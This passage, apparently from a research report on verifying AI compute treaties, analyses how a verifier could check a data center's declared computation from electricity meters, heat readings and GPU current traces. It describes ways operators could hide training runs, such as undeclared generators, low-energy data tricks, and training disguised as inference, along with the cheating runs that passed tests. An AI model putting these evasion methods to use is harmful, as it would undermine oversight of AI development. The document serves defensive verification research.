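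Even at one site, the ratio changes with the weather. The chillers that cool the water use more power in hot weather. In cold weather, the operator may be able to turn them off and let outside air cool the water instead. The ratio also depends on the load, because some pumps and fans draw about as much power when the servers are half idle as when they are busy.

Suppose the example facility's PUE averages 1.20 over the year but is 1.15 in a cool month. A feed reading of 26.4 MW in that month means an IT load of 22.96 MW. A verifier who uses the annual average would calculate 22 MW and miss 960 kW, enough to power 96 servers. If those servers ran at the facility's declared rate all month, they would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations, not far below the 10^24 at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run.

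The operator could create such a gap deliberately. It could run the cooling plant wastefully while the verifier establishes a baseline, then run it efficiently and use the saved power for undeclared servers without changing the meter reading at the utility feed.

Honest operators can also calculate PUE differently. Industry standards allow IT energy to be measured at the UPS output, the PDU output or the equipment itself. If 2% of the power is lost between the UPS and the servers, a UPS meter at the example facility shows 22.45 MW, which gives a PUE of 1.18 instead of 1.20. Fans inside a server count as IT load, while pumps in the building's cooling system count as overhead, so replacing server fans with liquid cooling can raise the PUE even if total consumption falls.

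A verifier can avoid most of this by metering the IT load directly at the UPS or PDU outputs. The feed meter then serves as a check on the total. The weather correction is still useful for that check, and a separate meter on the cooling plant would make it much more accurate.

### Paths around the meter

A flow key measurement point in a nuclear plant is useful only if material cannot enter by another route, and the same applies to electricity. The account for the whole site is:

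grid feeds + on-site generation + battery discharge = IT load + cooling + losses + battery charging + power sent back to the grid

If the verifier leaves out a term on the left, the operator can use it to run undeclared equipment without affecting the readings.

On-site generation is becoming a large part of data centers' power supply. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis had a power capacity of 280 to 300 MW in 2025, according to an estimate by interface. That July, the county health department gave the company an air permit for 15 gas turbines with a combined capacity of about 247 MW. With turbines like these running, the meter on the grid connection might record only part of a data center's consumption, or none of it if the turbines supplied the whole load. *How to Catch a GPU* describes off-grid generation as a relatively easy way to conceal a facility's consumption, and warns that policies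 encouraging data centers to bring their own power may make such generation look normal.

For a declared site, the remedy is a meter on each generator's output and perhaps another on its fuel supply. A revenue meter can help when a site sends surplus power to the grid, since ERCOT requires separate totals for energy flowing in each direction. A meter that recorded only the net amount would give the same reading for a site that imported nothing as for one that imported and exported equal amounts.

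Backup generators are less conspicuous, since almost every large data center has them. They can run a site for long periods if fuel keeps arriving. Maksimov reports that voltage fluctuations in Virginia once caused 60 data centers to switch from the grid to on-site generators. Their utility meters would have shown a sudden fall in consumption while the computers kept working.

Running the whole example facility on diesel would be hard to hide for long. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so the facility would need about 170,000 liters a day, or five large tanker trucks. A hidden 1 MW load would need only about 6,500 liters a day, which one or two truck deliveries a week could supply along with fuel for routine generator tests. An output meter on every generator would detect this more reliably than counting trucks.

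Second feeds are easier because they are large and permanent, but they need separate readings. Engineers can join the current transformers of two circuits so that one meter shows the sum. ERCOT advises against this and, where it is unavoidable, requires a way to test each transformer individually.

If one meter at a shared substation covers both the declared facility and a neighboring factory, the operator can attribute unexplained power use to the factory. The verifier then needs meters on the lines to each building and has to check that nobody has connected the lines beyond those meters.

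Utilities already deal with unmetered paths on a small scale. On some three-wire connections, two current transformers are enough to measure all three conductors, but only if nothing draws current from a single conductor to the ground. A device connected that way could be measured incorrectly. For one arrangement of this type, ERCOT requires a drawing of every power transformer behind the meter, a new drawing whenever someone adds one, and a yearly check by the utility. A verifier would need similar requirements for the whole data center, with inspections to confirm the drawing. Baker and colleagues say inspectors should look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

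Reconciling the feed meter with the PDU meters can also expose undeclared racks connected between them, if the racks draw enough power. A single 40 kW rack would fall within the 124 kW error at the feed, but 50 such racks would draw 2 MW, which the verifier could easily detect if it had also metered the cooling plant.

### Checking the reading against heat

Nearly all the electricity that servers draw becomes heat, whichever cable or generator it came from, so measuring the heat could reveal power from an unmetered source. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing power readings with the cooling equipment, the electrical equipment and the heat a site gives off.

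In liquid-cooled racks, metal plates on the chips pass heat to water or another coolant. This heat moves through a loop in the rack to a larger loop for the building, then to chillers, and finally to cooling towers or similar equipment outside. In air-cooled halls, large air-handling units can transfer the heat to the same building loop. A heat meter on that loop measures the flow and the temperature of the water on its way out and back:

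heat in watts = flow in kilograms per second × 4,186 × temperature rise in °C

The example facility has to pump 526 kilograms of water a second to remove 22 MW of heat with a 10 °C rise in water temperature. An error of 0.1 °C in the temperature difference changes the result by 1%, and the flow meter adds its own error. The error limits in the European standard for heat meters add up to about 4% for a common class of instrument under these conditions. This equals 0.9 MW, roughly seven times the combined error of the electricity meter and its transformers.

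The check is therefore too coarse to find a few hidden racks, but it could detect several megawatts from an undeclared generator. It works poorly over short periods because the water stores heat. If the loop holds 500 tonnes, warming it by 1 °C absorbs as much energy as the IT equipment uses in 95 seconds. This storage hardly matters over a day unless the site has large tanks of chilled water.

The position of the sensors in the cooling water determines which electrical reading to compare with the heat measurement. Before the chillers, the water carries heat from the servers and from some pumps and power equipment. After the chillers, it also carries the energy the chillers used, so the measured heat should be closer to the site's total electricity use. Neither measurement includes heat that leaves through ventilation or the walls. An operator could give hidden servers a separate cooling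 system that bypasses the meter, but would then have to conceal pipes or exhaust vents as well as cables.

Water consumption is a cruder check at sites with evaporative cooling towers. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 million joules, so removing 22 MW of heat entirely by evaporation takes about 790 tonnes of water a day. In cool weather, the air carries away more of the heat and the towers use less water.

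### What data centers already disclose

The European Union has the most systematic reporting scheme. Under rules from 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power must report each site's total energy use, IT energy use, water use, reused heat, server capacity and data traffic once a year for the previous calendar year. The public sees only national and EU-wide totals. Data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection are exempt, although a verifier might be particularly interested in them.

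The United States had no equivalent federal requirement by the middle of 2026. Maksimov describes a voluntary pilot survey by the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, of 196 data center operators in Texas, Washington State and the area around Washington, D.C. The survey covers energy sources, electricity consumption, servers and cooling. The agency plans a second voluntary survey and has said it intends to conduct a mandatory national survey, but has set no timetable for the mandatory one.

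Grid regulators have concentrated on reliability. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the high-voltage grid, issued its highest-level alert about the behavior of large computing loads and urged grid companies to collect detailed information about them. Its standards do not bind the data centers themselves. According to Maksimov, most large loads also lack real-time monitoring at the site, so engineers investigating a disturbance must rely on recorders elsewhere on the grid.

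Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires new customers of 75 MW or more to disclose their on-site backup generation when they apply for a connection. These disclosures could help a verifier list the possible supply paths, but they describe equipment rather than energy use over time.

Companies voluntarily publish even less. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major AI data center operators, in which only Google reported the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers separately from the rest of the business. She recommends a mandatory federal survey that would split AI energy into training and inference. The survey would give a verifier a useful declaration to test, but the operator would still supply the split.

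Even an accurate annual energy figure is too coarse to test a claim about computation. A hidden training run of 10^24 operations would occupy the example facility for about half a percent of a year. If the run replaced declared work that drew the same power, the annual total would not change.

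## How much computation an energy reading leaves unexplained

A good meter and its transformers can measure the example facility's electricity to within about half a percent. Converting that reading into a number of operations adds a much larger error, because the operator partly controls the energy used per operation. To find how large this error can get, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation an accelerator could perform while using no more energy than the declared work alone might have needed. They then measured the quantities in the calculation on NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100.

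### From operations to watts

The calculation starts from a model of power draw:

P(t) = r(t) × F(t) + P0(t)

P(t) is the power at time t, in watts, and F(t) is the number of operations per second. r(t) is the energy that each operation adds, given here in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. P0(t) is the overhead, the power the equipment would draw without performing any operations, such as the power lost to current leaking through idle transistors. A chip that performs 200 trillion operations a second at 1.5 pJ each, with an overhead of 80 watts, draws 380 watts.

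Over a whole inspection period, the model becomes:

E = r × N + E0

Here E is the total energy, N the total number of operations, r their average energy and E0 the energy used by the overhead. The meter gives the verifier only E. Suppose it records 1,000 joules, and the verifier knows from another source that the overhead used 200. The other 800 joules could have powered 800 trillion operations at 1 pJ each or 400 trillion at 2 pJ each, and the reading would be the same.

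### What changes the energy per operation

Chips use energy mainly when their transistors switch. The energy of an operation is roughly

r = a × k × V²

where k is the electrical capacitance of the circuits involved in the operation, a is the share of them that actually switches, and V is the supply voltage. The number format and the use of memory determine k, and the data determine a. The clock speed does not appear in the formula, because a faster clock raises the number of operations and the power in the same proportion. It matters indirectly, since a chip needs a higher voltage to run faster.

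Number format has the largest effect. A circuit that multiplies 32-bit numbers is much bigger than one that multiplies 8-bit numbers. In the A100 tests, switching from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers typically cut the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5.

The format can also change how many operations a calculation needs. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compares two ways of multiplying matrices of 32-bit numbers on NVIDIA's GB200. One uses 32-bit arithmetic directly. The other splits each number into three 16-bit pieces and multiplies every pair of pieces, which takes nine times as many multiplications. Splitting was still about 40% more energy-efficient for larger matrices, because the direct method took more than twice as long.

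The data affect a chip's power because a bit that keeps its value uses little energy. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin et al., 2022) found that the power of an NVIDIA A100 varied by up to 67% between matrix multiplications of the same size with different values. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the high-power case also ran about 4% slower, so it used roughly 74% more energy per operation. The same paper describes later experiments in which the values changed the power by nearly 40% while the running time stayed the same to within microseconds, so timing the work would not have revealed the difference. *ZYFA* (2026) reports that the data also affect AMD's MI355X, whose clock slows down as the numbers change more from one operation to the next.

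Fetching a number from a chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory next to the arithmetic circuits. Large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times, so this made a difference of only about 4% in the A100 tests. The difference would be larger for programs that reuse numbers less. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found in *Joule is FLOP* that moving data took 17.9% of the energy of a large multiplication on NVIDIA's newer B200. Rewriting the program to move less data cut the total energy by 5.5% without changing the calculation.

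Operators change the voltage whenever they adjust the clock or limit a chip's power, and they have ordinary reasons to do so. Liu, Zapater and colleagues (2025), in *GreenLLM*, ran a language model on A100s at clock speeds from 0.21 to 1.41 GHz. Processing prompts took the least energy at about 1 GHz, because slower runs lasted longer and used more energy on overhead, while faster runs needed more voltage. In a test with realistic traffic, limiting the clock to about 0.75 GHz cut total energy by 47% from the default settings. *Green500* (2026), which measured a whole computing cluster, found that limiting each accelerator to 450 watts instead of 700 reduced energy use by 20% and performance by 11%. Such settings save the operator money, so a verifier could hardly treat them as suspicious.

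### Two limits on hidden work

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. The operator controls everything else. Let D be the number of declared operations and H the number of hidden ones. The total energy is then:

E = r_D × D + r_H × H + E0

The verifier knows E and D. It does not know the energy of a declared operation (r_D), the energy of a hidden operation (r_H) or the overhead, but it can measure the range in which each one falls. The most energy that an honest run could use is r_max × D + E0_max, where both values are at the top of their ranges. If the verifier wants to avoid accusing honest operators, it can raise an alarm only above that total. Putting the two expressions together and solving for H gives the most hidden work that causes no alarm:

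H ≤ [(r_max − r_D) × D + (E0_max − E0)] ÷ r_H

The right-hand side is largest when the declared work, the overhead and the hidden operations all use as little energy as possible:

H ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × D + ΔE0] ÷ r_H,min

ΔE0 is the width of the overhead range. If the operator runs the declared work with overhead at the low end of that range, the verifier still has to allow for overhead at the high end. The operator can use the energy difference for hidden work.

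To compare chips of different sizes, divide both sides by M, the number of operations the chip could perform in the period at its peak rate in the declared format. Write u for D ÷ M, the declared utilization:

energy limit = u × (r_max − r_min) ÷ r_H,min + ΔE0 ÷ (r_H,min × M)

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share u of the period, which leaves at most 1 − u for anything else. If the hidden work uses a format in which the chip is γ times as fast, then:

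capacity limit = (1 − u) × γ

Hidden work cannot exceed either limit, so its upper bound, β, is the smaller of the two. More declared work raises the energy limit, because the uncertainty grows with energy use, and lowers the capacity limit, because less of the chip is free.

### Measurements on the A100

The main tests used one A100 in a shared computing cluster. The team ran matrix multiplications whose operation counts they could calculate exactly. Multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, for example, takes 2 × 2,048³ operations, or about 17 billion. They ran these multiplications for about 1.5 seconds at a time and divided the energy used by the number of operations. They tried 60 combinations of number format, memory use and data, with data ranging from all zeros to patterns that flip as many bits as possible. For 16-bit floating-point work, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per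 operation.

Processing random numbers, which the team used to represent ordinary work, took about as much energy as processing the most demanding patterns. The energy use of honest work would therefore often be near the top of the range, and a verifier who lowered the alarm threshold to catch more hidden work would soon flag honest runs.

To measure the overhead, the team took 25 power readings of the chip in five idle states. The chip drew as little as 62.9 watts before any program had started and as much as 96.2 watts just after heavy work. With a 5% allowance for meter error, the range is 41.2 watts wide.

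Dividing total energy by the number of operations would overstate the energy that hidden operations add, because the total includes overhead that the chip draws anyway. The team instead ran a fixed amount of declared work in each ten-second period and added varying amounts of hidden work. Energy rose linearly, by 0.53 pJ for every extra 8-bit integer operation and 0.77 pJ for every extra 16-bit one. The hidden work consisted of multiplying zeros, the case that uses the least energy. To allow for statistical error, the bound uses lower values of 0.51 and 0.76 pJ.

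An A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit formats and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. If the declared work is 16-bit and the hidden work 8-bit, the limits are:

energy limit = 2.14u + 0.26

capacity limit = 2 × (1 − u)

| Declared utilization | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 21.6% | 0.72 | 1.57 | 0.72 |
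| 40% | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The worst case is a β of 1.16, at a declared utilization of 42%. At that level, the energy total is consistent with more hidden operations than the chip could perform in the declared format over the whole period. This is possible only because 8-bit operations run faster than 16-bit ones. The team's programs ran 8-bit work only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit work. At the speeds they reached, the worst-case β would be 0.91.

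These figures assume that the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work. Without that check, a declared operation could have used anywhere from 0.79 to 19.5 pJ.

An inspection would probably produce a wider range. The team read the energy from a counter on the chip and trusted it as it would a laboratory instrument, although NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the counter. A verifier's external meter would also record power-supply losses and perhaps cooling, making the overhead more uncertain.

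### A cheating run that passed the test

The 1.16 is an upper bound, and a real operator might not get close to it. It assumes the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work, and perhaps no single run can combine all three. To find out how much computation an operator could actually hide on a chip, Kimpson and colleagues ran matched pairs of ten-second runs on another A100.

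Both runs in a pair performed the same number of declared 16-bit operations. The honest run processed data that take a lot of energy, while the cheating run processed data that take little and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit operations. A cheating run passed the test if its energy use stayed below the average for honest runs plus three standard deviations.

The accepted runs hid 0.19, 0.29 and 0.41 of the chip's capacity at declared utilizations of 10%, 15% and 21.6%. In the 10% case, the two runs used 1,291 and 1,279 joules, a difference of 0.9%. The 0.41 result passed by a similarly narrow margin. Above a utilization of about 24%, the team's programs no longer fit into the ten seconds. The true worst case for an A100, with the declared format checked, is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

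The hidden operations in these runs took about 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which accomplishes nothing. By comparison, 8-bit layers of a real language model processing real text took at least 2.54 pJ per operation. At that rate, the energy used for 0.41 would have been enough for about 0.09. The experiment proves that an energy total does not determine the number of operations, but it does not show that useful work can be hidden on the same scale.

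### Re-running the declared work

The cheating runs passed because the verifier did not know how much energy the declared work should have taken. It could find out by rerunning some of that work on computers it trusts. Baker and colleagues describe how this might work. For training, the verifier would pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, rerun the training from the earlier one and check whether the result matches the later one. For inference, it would rerun a random sample of prompts and compare the answers.

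Re-running the declared work provides evidence that it took place, which is otherwise an assumption behind the bound. It also shows how much energy the work needs with the data the operator used.

An operator could submit a program that loads results prepared in advance instead of calculating them, and it might still reproduce the declared checkpoints perfectly. Matching checkpoints are therefore imperfect evidence that the work took place. Baker and colleagues list several defenses. The verifier could require verifiably random starting values and a random order for the training data, and could test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data supposedly used just before it. Researchers have done only limited testing of these methods. Random ordering also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the training data do not exist in advance.

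Honest work can fail to match too, because results depend slightly on the chip model and on random variation in the hardware. The verifier would need to control this variation or know how large it normally is.

A record made while the work is running would help to check the operator's declaration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting and timestamping all traffic into and out of a data center. The operator would later have to show that the declared work matches the recorded traffic.

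The main problem with the energy measurement is that the verifier's chips differ from the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s of the same type, and the results agreed to within 2 to 3%. They assumed that re-running would leave an error of 0.05 pJ per operation, which lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34. With an error of 0.2 pJ, which they use to represent chips from different manufacturers, the worst case would be 0.54.

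Three extra chips are a small sample. *PRISM* (2025) reports timings from more than 20,000 NVIDIA accelerators in working clusters, where the time for the same matrix multiplication varied between chips by 1.6 to 14%, depending on the test. These timings don't measure energy directly, but much of the variation came from chips running at different clock speeds, which usually means different voltages and so different energy per operation.

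Predictions of a chip's power and energy use can be very accurate when the operator cooperates. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) predicted an accelerator's power from its utilization with an error of about 10%, which fell to about 1% with a separate model for each number format and batch size. The B200 model in *Joule is FLOP* had an average energy error of 0.69%. The 1% and 0.69% errors are both smaller than the 1.6% needed to detect 10^24 hidden operations in a month at the example facility. However, both models need information about what the chip did, such as counts of its operations and memory transfers, which a verifier with only a power meter does not have.

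### Observing the clock

The reduction to 0.34 depends on knowing the operator's clock speed. The verifier might re-run the declared work at a high clock speed and measure the energy it uses. If the operator ran the work more slowly and at a lower voltage, the work used less energy than the verifier measured, and the operator could have used the difference for hidden work.

The cluster did not let Kimpson and colleagues set the clock speed, so they estimated this effect from the typical voltage range of modern chips instead of measuring it. A voltage variation of 10% either way changes the energy per operation by a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5. Given this uncertainty, re-running the work lowers β only from 1.16 to about 1, so it adds little to the energy account unless the verifier also knows the clock speed.

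The verifier might learn the chip's clock speed from a report by the chip that the operator cannot falsify, from an agreement that requires a fixed clock, or from an antenna near the rack that picks up the radio emissions circuits give off at their clock frequency. According to the paper, none of these methods is ready for use. The paper gives no separate value of β for a verifier who observes the clock but does not re-run the work.

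### Assumptions about the hidden work

The remaining reductions depend on what the verifier assumes about the hidden work, because it cannot re-run undeclared work.

If the hidden work is assumed to use 16-bit numbers, each hidden operation takes more energy and the chip no longer gains speed from a smaller format. The worst case then falls from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier has also re-run the declared work at a known clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues consider the 16-bit assumption reasonable for anyone secretly training an advanced model, because they do not think training one from scratch in 8-bit integers is practical.

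Alternatively, the verifier could assume that hidden 8-bit operations take at least as much energy as the language-model layers the team measured. This raises the minimum from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ and lowers β from 0.34 to 0.071. But the reduction rests on two arrangements of a single layer from one model, and the team does not claim that all useful work takes this much energy. The verifier also cannot combine the two assumptions, because the team did not measure the added energy of hidden 16-bit training on real data.

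The last step excludes the cold readings from the overhead range, because a chip that is busy throughout the period cannot draw as little power as one that has not started a program. This narrows the range from 41.2 watts to 31.3 watts and lowers β from 0.071 to 0.059, the lowest value under the paper's listed conditions. The overhead accounts for about 70% of what remains. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly would lower β to about 0.030.

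### Hidden operations at the example facility

The example facility has H100s, and nobody has measured β for them, so applying the A100 figures to it is only an illustration. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) calculates an H100's 16-bit peak by multiplying 132 processing blocks by 4,096 operations per block per clock cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second. The result is 989 trillion operations a second, about 1% below the round figure of 10^15, which is too small a difference to change the facility's monthly capacity of 4.2 × 10^25 operations.

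| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Hidden operations in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Energy total and declared format, upper bound | 1.16 | 4.9 × 10^25 |
| Energy total and declared format, hidden work is 16-bit | 0.66 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Energy total and declared format, amount hidden in an actual test | 0.41 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Declared work re-run at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
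| Declared work re-run at a known clock speed, hidden work is 16-bit | 0.23 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Declared work re-run at a known clock speed, hidden work costs as much as the measured layers | 0.071 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| As in the row above, with the overhead of a busy chip | 0.059 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The computation hidden in the actual test, scaled up to the whole facility, would come to 17 times the draft treaty limit of 10^24 operations proposed by Scher and colleagues in one month. That would also exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25, and the total would pass the former US threshold of 10^26 in under six months.

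Even under the strictest conditions, the computation left unexplained each month is 2.5 times the level the treaty bans. It is nearly as much as the 3 × 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues give for training DeepSeek-V3, and 25 times their proposed limit of 10^23 on further training of existing models. At that rate, the total would reach the European threshold in four months.

The facility's declared utilization makes some difference. The 0.41 result came from a chip with a declared utilization of 21.6%. This facility declares 40%, and at that level the team's cheating programs would not have fitted into the available time. The strictest bound reaches 0.059 only on a chip that is almost fully occupied. At 40% the same formula gives 0.048, or 2.0 × 10^24 operations a month, which is still twice the treaty's ban threshold.

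The type of operation also affects the comparison. The former US threshold counted both integer and floating-point operations, but the European threshold counts only floating-point operations. Most of the table assumes that the hidden work uses 8-bit integers, so the 16-bit rows are more relevant to a hidden training run. In those rows, with re-running and a known clock speed, the monthly amount is just below the European threshold and nearly ten times the treaty's.

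A longer observation period does not reduce β. An operator can use the same energy margin every day, so the amount of computation it can hide keeps growing. A smaller facility can hide less. At a β of 0.059, a site with fewer than about 6,500 H100s could not hide 10^24 operations in a month. At a β of 0.41, the limit would be about 940 chips.

The meter contributes little to the problem. If each H100's overhead were as uncertain as an A100's, the facility's total would be uncertain by 675 kW, more than five times the combined error of the feed meter and its transformers. The calculation also ignores how power varies over time, which Kimpson and colleagues use to detect training in a companion paper.

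Multiplying a single-chip figure by 16,384 is a simplification. Both limits would grow in proportion to the number of chips if the chips were identical and all ran one declared format. In a real data center, the operator can divide the work unevenly among chips and formats. The operator can also switch some chips off, which reduces their overhead below anything the team measured on an idle A100. Kimpson and colleagues leave the bound for a whole facility as an open question.

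Baker and colleagues suggest that a power reading could at least give the verifier a list of possible workloads for each server, and that the operator would have to produce the results of one of them. They also give an example of how this can fail if the verifier judges each server separately. Suppose one server's reading fits either 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B, while another's fits either 200 units of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but has run 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. Half of its work is hidden even though each declaration matches its reading. Baker and colleagues would prevent this by requiring operators to assign each job to the servers that do it most efficiently, so the verifier would have to examine the declarations for all the servers together.

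## What a power trace shows about the kind of work

Changes in a data center's power over time can indicate the kind of work it is doing, because a large training run makes the whole facility's power rise and fall about once a second, while inference normally does not. An energy total leaves out this variation. Two recent studies measured the current flowing into a single accelerator to tell training from other work. A third simulated the readings of a meter that covers an entire facility.

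### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, the accelerators must combine their corrections at every step, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished and the corrections are combined. They therefore draw high power together while calculating, then less while waiting.

*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cycle from published measurements. In their model, a cycle lasts about a second, calculation fills 55 to 80% of it, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), which presents a design for smoothing racks' power draw, gives a much steeper drop of 80% within milliseconds for the H100. The figures may differ partly because some programs do much of the exchange while still calculating, which makes the dips shallower.

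If all the accelerators at the example facility worked on one job, a 30% drop from their 11.5 MW maximum would be about 3.4 MW, and an 80% drop would be about 9.2 MW. Both are far larger than the 124 kW error at the feed. That error is mostly a fixed offset, so it has little effect on a repeating pattern in the power trace.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this pattern on up to 16 servers with four H100s each. Software read the power ten times a second while the servers adapted a language model with 70 billion parameters to a new task. The standard deviation of the fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers, which is consistent with synchronized steps. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so their standard deviation would have grown only with the square root of that number. If each of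 the example facility's 2,048 servers fluctuated by 1 kW, the total would vary by about 2 MW if they were in step, but by only about 45 kW if they were independent.

Synchronized power swings also occur at full scale. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes them at a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 accelerators. Meta considered them a risk to the grid and to its own electrical equipment.

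Inference has a short cycle too, since a server generates one token for each request and then starts on the next token. But requests join and leave at every step, so the cycle's length keeps changing. New prompts add brief bursts of power at irregular times, and separate copies of a model are not synchronized. The power fluctuations therefore spread over a wide range of frequencies instead of concentrating at one. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of cloud data centers in which synchronized peaks brought training clusters to within about 3% of their power limit, while inference clusters stayed about 21% below theirs.

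### Current probes on a single accelerator

An accelerator working alone doesn't wait for others, so its power trace lacks the deep dips of a large run. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power draw of one fully occupied A100, about 370 watts, by only a few watts. But a fast probe near the chip can pick up other details.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings a second. The traces cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training. Another 25 workloads were unrelated to AI or left the GPU idle.

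The classifier is a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on each trace. It first separates AI work from other work, then training from inference. Most of its 30 features describe frequencies in the trace, and none depends on the overall size of the current. It was right 97% of the time on language models that were not in its training data.

The most recognizable part of training was the optimizer update, when the program adjusts the model's parameters. This step mostly moves data in and out of memory, so it draws less current than the calculations before it. Inference has no equivalent step. Every training trace in the study contained at least one complete update, which made the classifier's task easier.

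Most of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the number of readings by a factor of 256, the classifier did almost as well. The same reduction would lower the example facility's data rate from 328 gigabytes a second to about 1.3.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and recorded another 680 traces. A classifier trained only on undisguised work caught the disguise that was hardest to detect 30 to 74% of the time. They also tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught each of the three easier disguises at least 99% of the time, but the hardest only 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a check for the dip that an optimizer update causes raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. They added that check after they knew which disguise had worked, so the result is weaker evidence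 about disguises that nobody has tried. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%.

These results were all measured, but on only one card. Classifiers that use the chip's own telemetry can cheaply test many more cards, but their readings pass through software that the operator controls.

Even 97% accuracy would be too low for judging single traces across a whole site. If the example facility ran only inference, a classifier that mislabeled 3% of the traces would misidentify the work on 490 accelerators every five seconds. A practical monitor therefore has to require repeated evidence before raising an alarm.

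### A monitor that knows only the declared work

A classifier of this kind also needs examples of training, including training disguised in any way the verifier can think of. Scher and Thiergart outlined an alternative in which the verifier records the permitted work on the operator's chips and later investigates anything that looks different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests this idea on one H200, with 23.4 hours of recorded current. At different times, the card ran a small, 168-million-parameter language model, trained it, did work unrelated to AI, and sat idle.

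Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and fitted an isolation forest only to the declared work, which was reading prompts, generating tokens and idling. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random. A window unlike the others is separated from them after only a few splits, so it gets a high score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in separate recordings of declared work exceeded it.

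The monitor checked a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. On the test day, the card ran 188 scored episodes of training during declared inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The monitor detected all 188, typically three seconds after the first training step. In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began. The study counted these as detections because the alarm was off for most of the time between episodes.

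The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the card was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for only 28 minutes. It raised no alarms during inference, but 28 minutes is too short to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 6.3 an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,860 an hour at the example facility, so a verifier with a probe on every accelerator would need a much stricter rule for raising alarms.

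Kimpson fitted a conventional classifier to labeled recordings from the same card, and it also caught all 188 episodes, with three false alarms in the 28 minutes of inference. The main benefit of modeling only the declared work is therefore that the verifier does not have to guess what the hidden work will look like.

The method depends heavily on the reference recordings, which the verifier has to make on a chip that the operator controls. When Kimpson included only token generation in the reference, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the card was idle, a failure that a verifier would notice immediately.

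Other mistakes produced no warning. In one test, Kimpson used idle recordings to set the threshold but left them out of the fitted model. The idle windows' high scores raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, while still raising no alarm on declared work. Training mixed into the reference recordings could also make the monitor miss episodes without warning.

To test a monitor that has raised no alarms, the verifier can run known training on the chip and check whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged 100% of such windows, while the one with the misplaced idle recordings flagged 0.17%. But with one contaminated reference, the monitor passed this test, flagging more than 99% of openly run training, and still missed a hidden run completely. The known training therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training would.

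Kimpson compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads, in which inspectors match a weapon against a template and must be sure the template is genuine. For a data center, the verifier would have to watch the reference recordings being made and spread them over several days. In an exploratory check using references from a single session, the method flagged an average of 29% of token generation on other days. The verifier would also have to record every kind of work in the declaration, and the study does not test the method on an operator that serves many models.

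### Following the rhythm at the facility's meter

The probes in these studies would have to go on individual accelerators, or at least on a sample of them. Kimpson and colleagues instead look for the once-a-second rhythm in the reading of a single facility meter. Their detection results are all simulated, because operators treat power traces from large sites as proprietary. They simulated training with Ko and Zhu's model, but had to build the inference model themselves and have not checked it against measured traces.

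In most of the simulations, one large job accounts for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, and several small training jobs share the rest. The verifier has to decide whether the large job is the declared inference or hidden training.

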